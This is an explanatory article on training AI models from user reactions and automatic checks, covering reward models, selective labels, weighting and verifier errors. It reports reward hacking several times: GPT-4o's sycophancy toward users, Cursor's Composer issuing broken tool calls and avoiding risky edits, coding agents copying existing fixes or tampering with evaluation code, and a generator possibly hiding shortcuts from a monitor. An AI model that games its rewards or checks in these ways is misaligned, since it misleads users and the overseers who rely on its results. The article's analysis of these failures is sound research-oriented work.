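Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight releases as improvements, but one of them, version 8, produced changes too small to distinguish from zero. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) clearly improved both measures. Better scores don't explain all of the gains. Version 9 introduced image generation, and in a separate comparison with text-only chat, images raised breadth by 1.7%, which accounts for that version's entire gain.

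Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic but the worst result with users. Its depth fell by 2.9% (±2.7%), a barely significant drop. The team concluded that the model had overfitted to the user conversations used to train the reward model, because the same reward model scored the older version higher on internal traffic. The team then capped win rates at 65%, with 60% as the ideal.

The team's own figures give little support for a 65% ceiling on win rate. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% on user traffic, and they had the two largest gains in breadth. Version 14 did so after the team set the ceiling, although the paper states that versions 13 to 15 kept to it. Excluding version 12, versions with higher win rates generally had larger gains in breadth. A strict ceiling would have blocked versions 11 and 14 as well as the bad release, version 12.

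The gap between the two win rates is a more promising warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12, and the next largest gap in the same direction was 11 points, for version 14. One failure isn't enough to determine where to set the limit, but it suggests that a team should score each new version on conversations from more than one source, because a single average would have hidden the problem.

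Retraining improved the reward model's accuracy on new conversations. A reward model trained on data up to the 23 September 2024 batch picked the annotators' preferred reply in 60.8% of that batch's live-chat comparisons. On the next three batches, the first less than a month later, it scored 50.3%, 50.0% and 51.3%, no better than guessing. Each retrained model scored 63% to 67% on the newest batch and lost little accuracy on older ones. Training the generator on prompts from conversations with its latest version, instead of earlier ones, raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%.

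Habits also passed from one model version to the next through the conversations, independently of the reward model. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model saw it, so it could not reward them directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the generator copying the style of earlier turns. If a released model overuses emojis, its conversations become the next model's prompts, so correcting the reward model won't stop the habit from being passed on. The team therefore began to clean the prompts as well.

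### Four biases in user signals

The models of user behaviour at first seemed as trustworthy as the main scorer. Predictions of whether users would continue or give a thumbs-up rose from version 7 to version 12, in line with the preference model. On closer study the team found four biases that a generator could exploit:

- Users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question. They wait for the final answer, so the model learns to prefer long answers to questions.
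- Users often give a thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict reactions by recognising the use.
- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the reaction, so the model gives too little weight to the latest reply.

These biases probably don't do equal harm. If the scorer gives a bonus to every reply in a romantic conversation, the bonus cancels when training compares replies to the same prompt. It still makes the scorer look more accurate than it is, because predicting which conversations attract reactions is easier than judging replies. A preference for long answers or flattery doesn't cancel, because the generator can make its replies longer or more flattering. The goodbyes in Han and colleagues' experiment are a clear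 example of the ending bias.

After version 12, the team stopped using these models as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. It kept two of them, for continuing and thumbs-up, to help rank candidate replies for the next version to imitate. This limits how much training can exploit the models' errors, because the ranking can only choose among replies that existing models already write. Nie and colleagues credit the change with keeping win rates below 70%, though their ceiling was 65%.

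### An update that users seemed to like

The best-known failure of training on user reactions was an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

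OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of what caused the sycophancy. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI doesn't attribute the problem to the thumbs-based reward alone, and it reports no experiment that separates that reward's effect from those of the other changes.

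A new reward can weaken an old one even if nobody lowers the old one's weight. In Meta's experiment, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 out of a total of 1.0. Adding hearts with a weight of 0.3 left helpfulness at 0.7 but reduced its share of the total from 70% to 54%. OpenAI hasn't published its own weights, so this example shows only how this can happen.

OpenAI's standard evaluations showed no problems before release, but the ones it used to decide on the release did not measure sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The company lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests. A model that has learned to please users will tend to do well on these ratings, so the A/B test was a poor check on the new reward.

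The testers' unease was the most useful warning OpenAI had. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

### Clicks on advertisements

A reward model can be much less accurate than Meta's heart scorer and still be useful. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues trained a model to rewrite advertisers' text so that more people click (*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Facebook advertisers had long tested several versions of an ad with the same image, title and target audience. The team took about 7 million pairs of human-written versions that differed only in the main text, each shown at least 2,000 times, and labelled the version with the higher click rate as the winner.

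The resulting scorer picked the winner in only about 57% of new pairs, partly because the labels are noisy. If one text has a true click rate of 3.0% and the other 3.3%, and 2,000 people see each, the better text will come out ahead only about 71% of the time. Facebook's system also favours versions that perform well as it learns, so the two texts may have had slightly different audiences.

The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model against the scorer, with penalties for length and for moving too far from the starting model. The score rose reliably, but the text eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. They recognised this as overoptimisation and chose an earlier checkpoint, using a small set of human judgements and a second reward model trained on different data.

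They tested that checkpoint for ten weeks on 34,849 advertisers. Those with the new model had a click rate 6.7% higher than those with a model that only imitated good advertisements (roughly 3.3% against 3.1%). The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more versions of their text, so some of the gain may come from Facebook's system having more versions to choose from.

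The study covers a single round of training. All the scorer's training data came from human writers, so the generator had no influence on it, and advertisers still had to approve each text before users saw it. The study shows that click data can train a useful scorer, but not what would happen if Meta retrained the scorer on clicks for the model's own text. Jiang and colleagues also used clicks as a substitute for purchases, which they rejected as too rare and noisy to train on.

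### Watch time with and without a reward model

A company with enough users can train directly on their reactions, without a scorer. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, tried training a model that recommends videos both with and without a scorer. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a direct reward based mainly on watch time. Raw watch time would favour long videos, so the system compares each viewing with the same user's past viewings of videos of similar length. Viewings in the top quarter of a batch get a reward of +1, an explicit "dislike" gets −1, and everything else gets zero.

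The table shows changes on Kuaishou's main app relative to the previous system.

| Measure | Reward model | Direct user signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Follows | +7.3% | +2.0% | +8.5% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |

All three versions had a new architecture, which was the main difference between the reward-model version and the previous system. The fairest comparison is therefore between the columns. Direct signals added 0.03 percentage points of time in the app, but the report gives no margin of error. The reward model did far better on likes, follows and comments because it had learned to predict a mixture of goals, while the direct reward was mostly watch time. The result shows that a system improves what its reward measures, but not whether a learned scorer is better or worse than the reactions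 themselves.

Kuaishou's engineers argue that direct feedback avoids reward hacking. It does avoid a scorer's mistakes, but user feedback can still be a poor measure of quality. Real users gave hearts to the goodbyes at Meta, and a video can hold someone's attention without being worth their time. When the new model handled every request for a test group at Kuaishou, comments on the main app rose by 29%, but views of newly uploaded videos fell by 45%. On a lighter version of the app, those views fell by 37%. Fewer views also mean less data on new videos for the next round of training.

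*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a two-week live test of a recommender that had improved on some reward-model measures. Its effects on the main measures of engagement were small and not statistically significant. Other teams therefore cannot assume they will see the 0.95 correlation that Meta reported between scores and hearts.

### What engineers write back

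Users also react in words, which they can use to explain what went wrong. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes training a coding assistant on its conversations with senior engineers at the company. A reply such as "no, revert it" shows that the engineer rejected the assistant's last piece of work, while moving straight on to a new request suggests approval.

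A language model labelled each of the engineers' replies positive, neutral or negative. It had to quote the words that justified the label and choose neutral when in doubt. After the opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive. Unlike these labels, Meta's hearts record only praise.

The Qwen team chose not to train a reward model on these labels. It argued that a fixed reward model would capture users' intentions poorly and that a stronger generator would learn to exploit the mismatch. Its method, Span-KTO, trains the model to make work users approved more likely and work they rejected less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the model. On neutral spans, the model learns to imitate the conversation.

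The team compared this with ordinary fine-tuning, which imitates everything in the same conversations. The share of tasks solved rose from 14.8% to 28.1% on Aone-bench, a private set of software tasks, and from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Simply discarding the rejected work made results worse than ordinary fine-tuning, so even that work contained something useful to learn.

These benchmarks measure the quality of the work itself, so the result is more convincing than a rise in approval would be. However, the team compared the best checkpoint from each method, which can make both look better than they are, and it didn't try a reward model on the same data. The experiment therefore supports learning from engineers' replies, but it doesn't show that a reward model would have done worse.

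### Why some of these systems worked

Neither the scorer's accuracy nor the number of training rounds explains the difference. The advertising scorer was barely better than chance on new pairs but led to more clicks, while the heart scorer predicted live results almost perfectly but led to needless goodbyes. Those goodbyes appeared after one round of training on hearts, whereas most of CharacterFlywheel's later releases did well.

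How a team builds its labels seems to matter more. Meta's advertising team compared ads that differed only in their text, and Kuaishou compared each viewing with the same person's viewings of similar videos. Both methods remove much of the effect that factors other than the output have on a user's reaction. The heart labels pooled every kind of conversation, so the scorer could learn that farewells tend to get hearts without learning whether a farewell was appropriate.

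It also helps to check the result with a measure not used in training. The Qwen team had coding benchmarks. The advertising team had people read the text, which helped it stop in time. OpenAI had expert testers but gave more weight to the users' response.

By this standard, some of the successes are less secure than they look. Jiang and colleagues trained on clicks and reported more clicks, and Han and colleagues did the same with hearts. The heart experiment looks worse partly because its researchers read the replies and counted the goodbyes. Clicks are probably closer to what an advertiser wants than hearts are to what a chatbot's user needs, but nobody has published the effect of the new advertisements on sales. No study here changed only the labels or only the checks, so the case for both rests on comparing products that differ in many other ways.

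## Missing results: learning only from what was let through

Meta could collect hearts only for replies its chatbot had sent. The software team has a similar limit, because its scorer picks one patch out of every eight and the tests run only on that patch. When the team retrains the scorer, the file contains results only for patches the old scorer picked.

As in the earlier example of long and short patches, test results correct the scorer when it overrates a kind of patch but seldom when it underrates one.

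### An underrated kind of patch

Suppose the team now tests every patch with a predicted chance of success of at least 50% and no others, and that the prediction for each kind of patch is the share of its past trials that passed. Patches that delete code pass 70% of the time, but by bad luck only 4 of the first 10 did. Their predicted chance of success is therefore 40%, so the team never tests one again.

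Bad luck of this size happens to about one in 21 kinds that truly pass 70% of the time, so the team would lose about five out of every 100 such kinds for good. The opposite mistake is temporary because the team keeps testing kinds that score well. If a kind that truly passes 30% of the time starts with 6 successes in 10, its score drops below 50% on average after six more trials.

The simplest remedy is random pass-through: testing a small random share of the patches that the scorer rejects. If the team lets through 5% of 1,000 rejected deletion patches, it gets 50 results, of which about 35 are successes. The estimate rises to (4 + 35)/(10 + 50), or 65%. The score would reach the cut-off after only about five results, and the team would then test deletion patches routinely.

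Pass-through causes extra failures. If another rejected kind passes only 20% of the time, 50 random tests of it will produce about 40 failures. In a test suite, these only use computing time, but a coding assistant would be showing its users 40 bad suggestions. Pass-through also gathers results slowly for rare kinds. If the generator writes 20 deletion patches a month, a 5% pass-through rate yields one result a month, and if training has stopped the generator from writing them, it yields none.

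A team can use its random tests better by giving more of them to kinds with few results than to kinds with hundreds, instead of testing every kind at a flat 5%. Four successes in ten are consistent with any true rate from 12% to 74% (the 95% confidence interval), so the scorer ruled that kind out on little evidence.

Parth Thakkar found a filter of this sort in GitHub Copilot in 2022, which Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. A small model with 11 inputs scored each situation, and Copilot showed no suggestion when the score was below 15%. Jackson et al. guess that the score predicted whether the user would accept. Users can't accept a suggestion they never see, so a filter retrained only on their responses would get no evidence that a suggestion it withheld would have been accepted.

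Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its autocomplete model, Tab, to decide when to make a suggestion instead of building a separate filter. It used rewards such as 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing, which makes a suggestion worthwhile when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and saw many fewer unwanted ones. But showing nothing earns zero whether or not the user would have welcomed a suggestion, so the model can learn that it should have made one only if it still occasionally makes suggestions in such situations.

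### Selective labels

The problem is older than reward models. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave it that name because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. In the paper's bail example, a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same asymmetry at a company that made small loans, which D'Amour advised. He could check whether the borrower had repaid when the AI system was stricter than the loan officers, but not when it was more lenient, because no loan had been made.

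The missing results also limit what a team can learn about a replacement scorer. Suppose a new scorer would send 300 past patches to the tests. The old scorer sent 200 of them, and 140 passed. The other 100 have no result, so the new scorer's pass rate could be anywhere from 47% (if all 100 would have failed) to 80% (if all 100 would have passed). D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that narrows this range by pooling data from two live decision systems that decide differently, but some patches will still have no result under either system.

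Updating a model on accepted cases alone is nonetheless the most common approach, according to *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021). A model trained that way estimates the chance of success among accepted cases, which can differ from the chance among all cases, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out. Suppose the engineers throw out most patches to a fragile module before testing and keep the few that look sound. If the file doesn't record what they noticed, the scorer will learn that patches to that module usually pass. An automatic gate has an advantage here because the team knows exactly what information the gate used.

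De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling some of the gaps with expert judgement. Where experts almost always refuse a case, the method treats the refusal as if it were the observed outcome. They tried it on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. It made little difference on the real data. In partly simulated data, where the staff's confident refusals were correct by design, a model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on the refused cases. Testing that model on the observed cases didn't reveal the problem.

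The method would be harmful in the team's loop because it assumes that consistent refusals are right, and the scorer was consistently wrong to refuse deletion patches. Recording each refusal as a failure would add hundreds of false results because of one unlucky run of ten.

### When a small difference takes everything

Selection can also magnify small but real differences. Predictive-policing software sends officers to areas with more recorded crime, the officers record what they find there, and the software trains on those records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn from the urn determines which area an officer visits, and the ball goes back in. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in too.

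If visits find crime 10% of the time in the first area and 11% in the second, the urn eventually sends virtually all visits to the second. If the rates are equal, the urn settles on a random split that depends on the balls it started with, so the software never learns that the areas are alike.

Not all of this applies to patches. Ensign and colleagues want police visits in proportion to crime, whereas the software team may be glad to concentrate on its best kind of patch. The urn also counts crimes without dividing by visits. A scorer trained on pass rates avoids this error for the kinds of patch that are still tested. The generator's training is more like the urn, because common kinds of patch supply most of the samples and so receive most of the reinforcement, and a slightly better kind can crowd out the rest. The team then stops getting results on the alternatives, which it will need if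 the codebase changes and one of them becomes the better choice.

Results that don't depend on the system's choices help a great deal. Residents, for example, report some crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. In one comparison based on estimated drug use in Oakland, the busier of two areas should have received 61% of visits. When only officers' discoveries counted, it received 100%. If residents' reports count as much as officers' discoveries and match the true rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives about 66%.

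Their full correction discards records from each area in proportion to how often the system sends officers there. If officers go to one area 90% of the time, the software drops 90% of the incidents they find there and 10% of those they find in the other. This worked in the urn model, and in simulations it kept PredPol, a commercial system, fluctuating around the right split. But if crime rates are equal in this example, it keeps only 18 of every 100 incidents. It also assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail otherwise.

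### Weighting the results that exist

Weighting corrects for selection without throwing records away. A result that had a 5% chance of existing counts 20 times, because it stands for about 20 similar cases, most of them unobserved. The method is called inverse-propensity weighting, the propensity being the chance that the system let the output through. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, give the general form:

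estimate = (1/n) × Σ result × p_new / p_old

Here n is the number of recorded outputs, p_old is the old system's probability of choosing each one, and p_new is the new system's probability of choosing it. To estimate the result of testing everything, the team sets p_new to 1, which makes each weight 1/p_old.

Suppose the scorer accepts 1,000 patches and rejects another 1,000. The team tests all the accepted patches, and 800 pass. It also tests a random 50 of the rejected patches, and 35 pass. The raw pass rate is 835/1,050, or about 80%. If each tested patch from the rejected group is given a weight of 20, the 35 passes count as 700, and the estimated pass rate for all 2,000 patches is 1,500/2,000, or 75%.

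The weights make the estimate noisy. With 50 random tests, the standard error on the rejected patches' pass rate is about 6 percentage points. With only 10, each result counts 100 times and the standard error rises to about 14 points. The variance grows without limit as the chance of selection approaches zero.

Swaminathan and Joachims discuss two ways to contain it:

- **Clipping** caps the weights. A cap of 10 would halve the noise in the example, but it would also count the 35 successes as 350, giving the rejected patches an estimated pass rate of 35%. That is below the cut-off, so the cap would restore the very mistake that the random tests had exposed.
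- **A variance penalty** favours new systems whose performance the records can estimate reliably. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes its effect as keeping the new system similar to the old one. It adds that computing the penalty takes a pass over the entire data, which scales badly, though a later method estimates it from random samples.

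A team should record each probability when it makes the choice. If it didn't, it can sometimes estimate them afterwards, as *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) does for the films or products that users choose to rate. But no weighting can help with outputs that had no chance at all. Under a fixed cut-off, p_old is zero for every patch below it, and Swaminathan and Joachims note that learning can then go wrong even with unlimited data. Weighting therefore depends on random pass-through and can't replace it. (The same ratio can also adjust old outputs to a changed generator.)

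### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor runs one of the fastest loops that any company has described. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explained how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on live use:

1. Users work with the current version, producing billions of tokens of interaction.
2. Cursor turns their responses into rewards.
3. It adjusts all the model's weights.
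4. It runs the new version on test suites to look for regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the current version. The account describes "reward signals" from users but mentions no learned reward model, so it is evidence about training a generator directly on results.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no margins of error or sample sizes for these figures.

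The loop also produced two reward hacks, both of which exploited missing results. Composer must issue correctly formatted tool calls to read files or run commands. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts were never penalized. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1. A valid attempt at a task with a 30% chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.4, while a broken call receives no reward or penalty. Training therefore discouraged valid attempts at hard tasks but did not discourage broken calls. Cursor fixed this by including the broken calls as negative examples.

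Swaminathan and Joachims had described a mathematical problem related to this hack eleven years earlier. If every recorded output has a positive loss, a new system that avoids all of them gets an estimated loss of zero, the best possible. They correct this by shifting the losses so that zero becomes the worst value. Cursor's fix follows the same principle, because leaving no result is no longer a way to avoid a bad one.

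In the other hack, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward came from its edits, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Its rate of editing began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

This behaviour can also inflate the share of edits that last. Suppose 80 easy edits last 90% of the time and 20 risky ones last 40% of the time, so 80 of the 100 last. If the model asks questions instead of making the risky edits, the share rises to 90%, but users end up with 72 lasting edits rather than 80. Cursor doesn't report how often Composer edited during the A/B tests, so the 2.28% gain is hard to interpret.

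Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but harder to sustain, because real users notice when a model isn't helping. "Each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report", they write. Their two cases give this little support. The broken calls persisted because Cursor had discarded the examples, so users' reactions to them never reached the training. For the questions, they credit monitoring and don't mention user complaints. Monitoring isn't unique to live training, either. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company also watched for odd behaviour in simulated sessions, and found the model writing long reasoning into code comments and using only the terminal.

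Jackson and colleagues state that the argument also requires the reward to capture what users want. Users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so their reactions did not reveal the problem.

Live training removes one opportunity for hacking, because a model that trains on real work has no simulation to exploit. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and tries tricks that earn reward in the simulation. A model trained live can still exploit gaps in the record of what happened, as Composer did twice.

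### Sparse and late results

Cursor usually gets a user's response within an hour of suggesting an edit. Stronger evidence, such as whether the code becomes part of the finished product, comes later and is available for far fewer outputs. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained scorers, which they call critics, on about 152,000 segments of work by the OpenHands coding agent. Each segment starts with a user's request and ends when the agent signals that it has finished.

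They used two kinds of result. One is whether engineers merged the pull request, the bundle of changes that the segment belonged to. This label existed for 6% of segments, and every segment in the bundle gets the same one. The other is code survival:

survival = the segment's lines still in the final merged code / all lines it added or changed

If 60 of the 100 lines written in a segment remain, its survival is 0.6. Only 4% of segments had a survival label, because the researchers had to trace each segment to a particular commit (a saved set of changes) and left out doubtful cases.

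To learn from the rest, they had OpenAI's o3 model check every segment against a rubric of 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a user asking to undo the work. They gave o3 the conversation but not the outcome. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to predict the features and the outcome.

In the table, AUC is the chance that the critic scores a random success above a random failure, measured on real merges or real survival, whichever the critic was trained to predict. The last column shows how often the critic chose a correct attempt from eight, on 148 SWE-bench issues where some attempts passed and others failed.

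| Training labels | AUC on real outcomes | Correct choice from eight |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests only | 0.45–0.48 | 45.6% |
| Merges | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merges and rubric | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival and rubric | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The critic trained only on benchmark tests predicted real outcomes no better than chance, so passing tests is a poor substitute for the results that users produce. Wang and colleagues also conclude that survival is a better label than merging, citing AUCs of 0.69 and 0.58. That comparison holds only for critics trained with the rubric. Without the rubric, the AUCs are 0.65 and 0.64, and they refer to different outcomes. The 0.69 also depends on counting a segment as a success only if every line survived. When half the lines were enough, the AUC was 0.54.

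The rubric improved selection more than the choice of result did, adding 15 points to the merge critic and 10 to the survival critic. It also made selection more consistent across generators. When choosing among four attempts, the survival critic without the rubric beat random choice by 7.0 points on Claude Sonnet 4.5's work but fell 8.1 points below it on Claude Opus 4.5's. With the rubric, it beat random choice by 3.9 and 2.6 points, respectively. The 148 issues exclude those where every attempt passed or every attempt failed, so the best critic's gain of 15.9 points comes to about 4.7 points over all 500 issues.

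Another model can use a rubric to grade work that never returned a result, including patches that a scorer rejected, but the grade is only that model's opinion of how the work went. On the benchmarks, segments that o3 marked as incomplete succeeded 21 percentage points less often than others. In real use, they succeeded one point more often. Actual results were also more useful for choosing training examples. A generator fine-tuned on segments whose code had fully survived solved 50.4% of SWE-bench issues, compared with 47.8% when it was fine-tuned on segments the critic picked and 46.6% before fine-tuning. The gain from the critic's picks was six issues out of 500, which could be chance.

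Selection also affects the critics' evaluation. Work that a user discarded before committing has no survival label, so the 0.69 applies only to committed segments. Random pass-through doesn't fill this gap, because users decide what gets committed. The team could instead ask engineers to judge a random sample of the discarded segments.

Late results create a similar bias for a team that retrains often. Suppose engineers eventually merge 60% of pull requests, but only half of those within a week. If the team retrains after a week and counts every open request as a failure, the merge rate will appear to be 30%. If it leaves out the open requests, it will learn mostly from changes that were quick to review, which are probably small. Jackson and colleagues expect the delay to grow as agents take on longer tasks. They expect users to respond less often, but to judge a complete piece of work when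 they do.

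## Passing the check without doing the task

With random tests and complete records, the software team can learn the test results for every kind of patch, but not whether those results are correct. A test suite runs a program on a limited set of inputs, so a patch that handles those inputs will pass even if it fails on others.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) collected 11,041 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, all from the 30 top-ranked coding agents. Stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. In one task, the original tests used only text passwords, and 25 patches that passed them failed on passwords of another type.

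### Wrong verdicts and what they teach

A false positive is a wrong output that the check accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of these errors in training on automatic rewards. Let FP be the share of wrong outputs that pass and FN the share of correct outputs that fail. If the errors depend on nothing else about the output, then

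pass rate = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × true success rate

Suppose the team's tests pass 20% of wrong patches and 90% of correct ones. A scorer trained on these results can be perfectly calibrated against the tests and still give 0.2 to a kind of patch that never works. The generator still learns to favor correct patches, but their reward is on average only 0.7 higher than that of wrong ones, instead of 1.

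Generators can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and accuracy still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. But a different model's training collapsed when they flipped 30%.

False positives do far more damage when the generator can learn to trigger them. In a controlled arithmetic task, a check that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" left true accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct check. When a trigger worked only half the time, the generator didn't learn to use it. Not every gap in a test suite causes this kind of collapse. One set of incomplete programming tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out problems.

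When a check rejects valid answers (false negatives), a scorer trained on its results learns to mark such answers down, and a generator learns to produce whatever form the check accepts. One generator began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

Tests written for a particular fix often reject other correct fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. The audit covered only hard problems, but even if all the other problems were sound, about 16% of the full benchmark would be faulty.

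An agent can still pass such a test if it has seen the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on the software's release notes. Rewarding those passes would teach a generator to rely on memory.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are also broken. For 9.4% of all tasks, the fault that human reviewers chose most often was that the tests checked too little. An AI-assisted review found this fault in 4.1% of tasks.

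### Tests built from pull requests

Training needs far more tasks than engineers can write by hand. *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team's paper, describes how the team builds them from past software changes:

1. A program takes a pull request that fixed a reported issue and separates the fix from the tests that came with it.
2. It restores the code to its state before the fix.
3. It creates a script that runs the tests and returns a pass or a fail.
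4. It checks that the old code fails and that the code with the human fix passes. If not, an AI agent repairs the script.

The last step shows that the tests can distinguish the broken code from one correct fix. They may still accept a wrong fix or reject a different correct one.

The team therefore had an AI agent judge whether each task's description was clear and whether the tests matched it, then compared the agent's labels with human ones. With worked examples and the human fix to consult, the agent reached 100% precision (the share of its positive labels that were right) and 83.1% recall (the share of actual positives it found) on clarity. On the more important question of whether the tests matched the description, it reached 75.9% precision and 87.2% recall, so about a quarter of its positive labels were wrong.

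Although this filter was imperfect, training on the tasks it kept improved results on two benchmarks and left results on SWE-bench Verified about the same. Faulty tasks were much more common among those the generator had never solved, so a team that assumes its unsolved tasks are just difficult may waste much of its training on them.

### Watching how the agent got there

Even good tests check only the finished code, so an agent can pass them by finding a copy of the original fix, which teaches it nothing about fixing bugs. The Qwen team closed several known leaks in the test environment, then reviewed its generator's attempts for this and other suspect behaviour.

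Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed. The agent retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72.3% of those passed, but the correlation between retrieving a solution and passing was weak across all attempts (0.054). The agent interfered with the evaluation code in 8.3% of attempts, and only 41.5% of those passed. These figures don't show what caused the passes and failures. Agents may interfere with the evaluation mostly when they are stuck, so the low pass rate doesn't prove that the tactic is ineffective.

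The team then added a monitor to training that searched the log of each attempt for suspicious behaviour and reduced the reward when it found any. An AI reviewer periodically checked recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three benchmarks.

| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no suspect behaviour ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
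| Passed with suspect behaviour ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by almost eight points, so a team that looked only at test results would have kept the worse generator.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the monitor that set the penalties also decided which passes were clean. A generator that learned to hide shortcuts from the monitor would get the same figures as one that had stopped using them. The AI reviewer gives some protection, but a better test would be for people who didn't help build the monitor to check a sample of the clean passes.

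In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when a rising pass rate hides falling quality. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 60% while the share of passes that are false rises from 10% to 30%, correct outputs fall from 45% to 42% of the total. False passes can lead to more false passes, because each one adds to the reward for producing similar outputs. The analysis assumes that the check never changes and never rejects correct work.

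### How much an imperfect score can gain

Selection with an imperfect score has a simple theory. Suppose that score and true quality both follow a normal distribution across patches, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is ρ. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove that if a team picks the highest-scoring of N patches, then

average quality of the chosen patch = ρ × average highest score among N patches

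The proof splits each patch's quality into ρ times its score plus a remainder, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. When score and quality are jointly normal, the remainder is independent of the score, so picking by score leaves the remainder's average at zero. The average gain in quality is therefore ρ times the gain from a perfect scorer, which has a correlation of 1.

For eight patches, the highest score averages 1.42. A scorer with a correlation of 0.5 would gain 0.71, and the team would need roughly 270 patches with it to match a perfect scorer's gain from eight.

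In this model, each extra point of score predicts ρ extra points of quality, however high the score already is. A poor scorer therefore slows the improvement from more selection but never reverses it. The gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments did fall, so the model must leave something out.

In other tests, the correlation is only a rough guide to how well a scorer chooses. In a larger programming test, a scorer with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved 0.32 of a perfect scorer's result when choosing among 4,096 programs. A language model that judged Python code had a correlation of only 0.12 but achieved 0.74 when choosing among 32. This measure compares total quality rather than improvement over a random choice, so even a random choice scores above zero.

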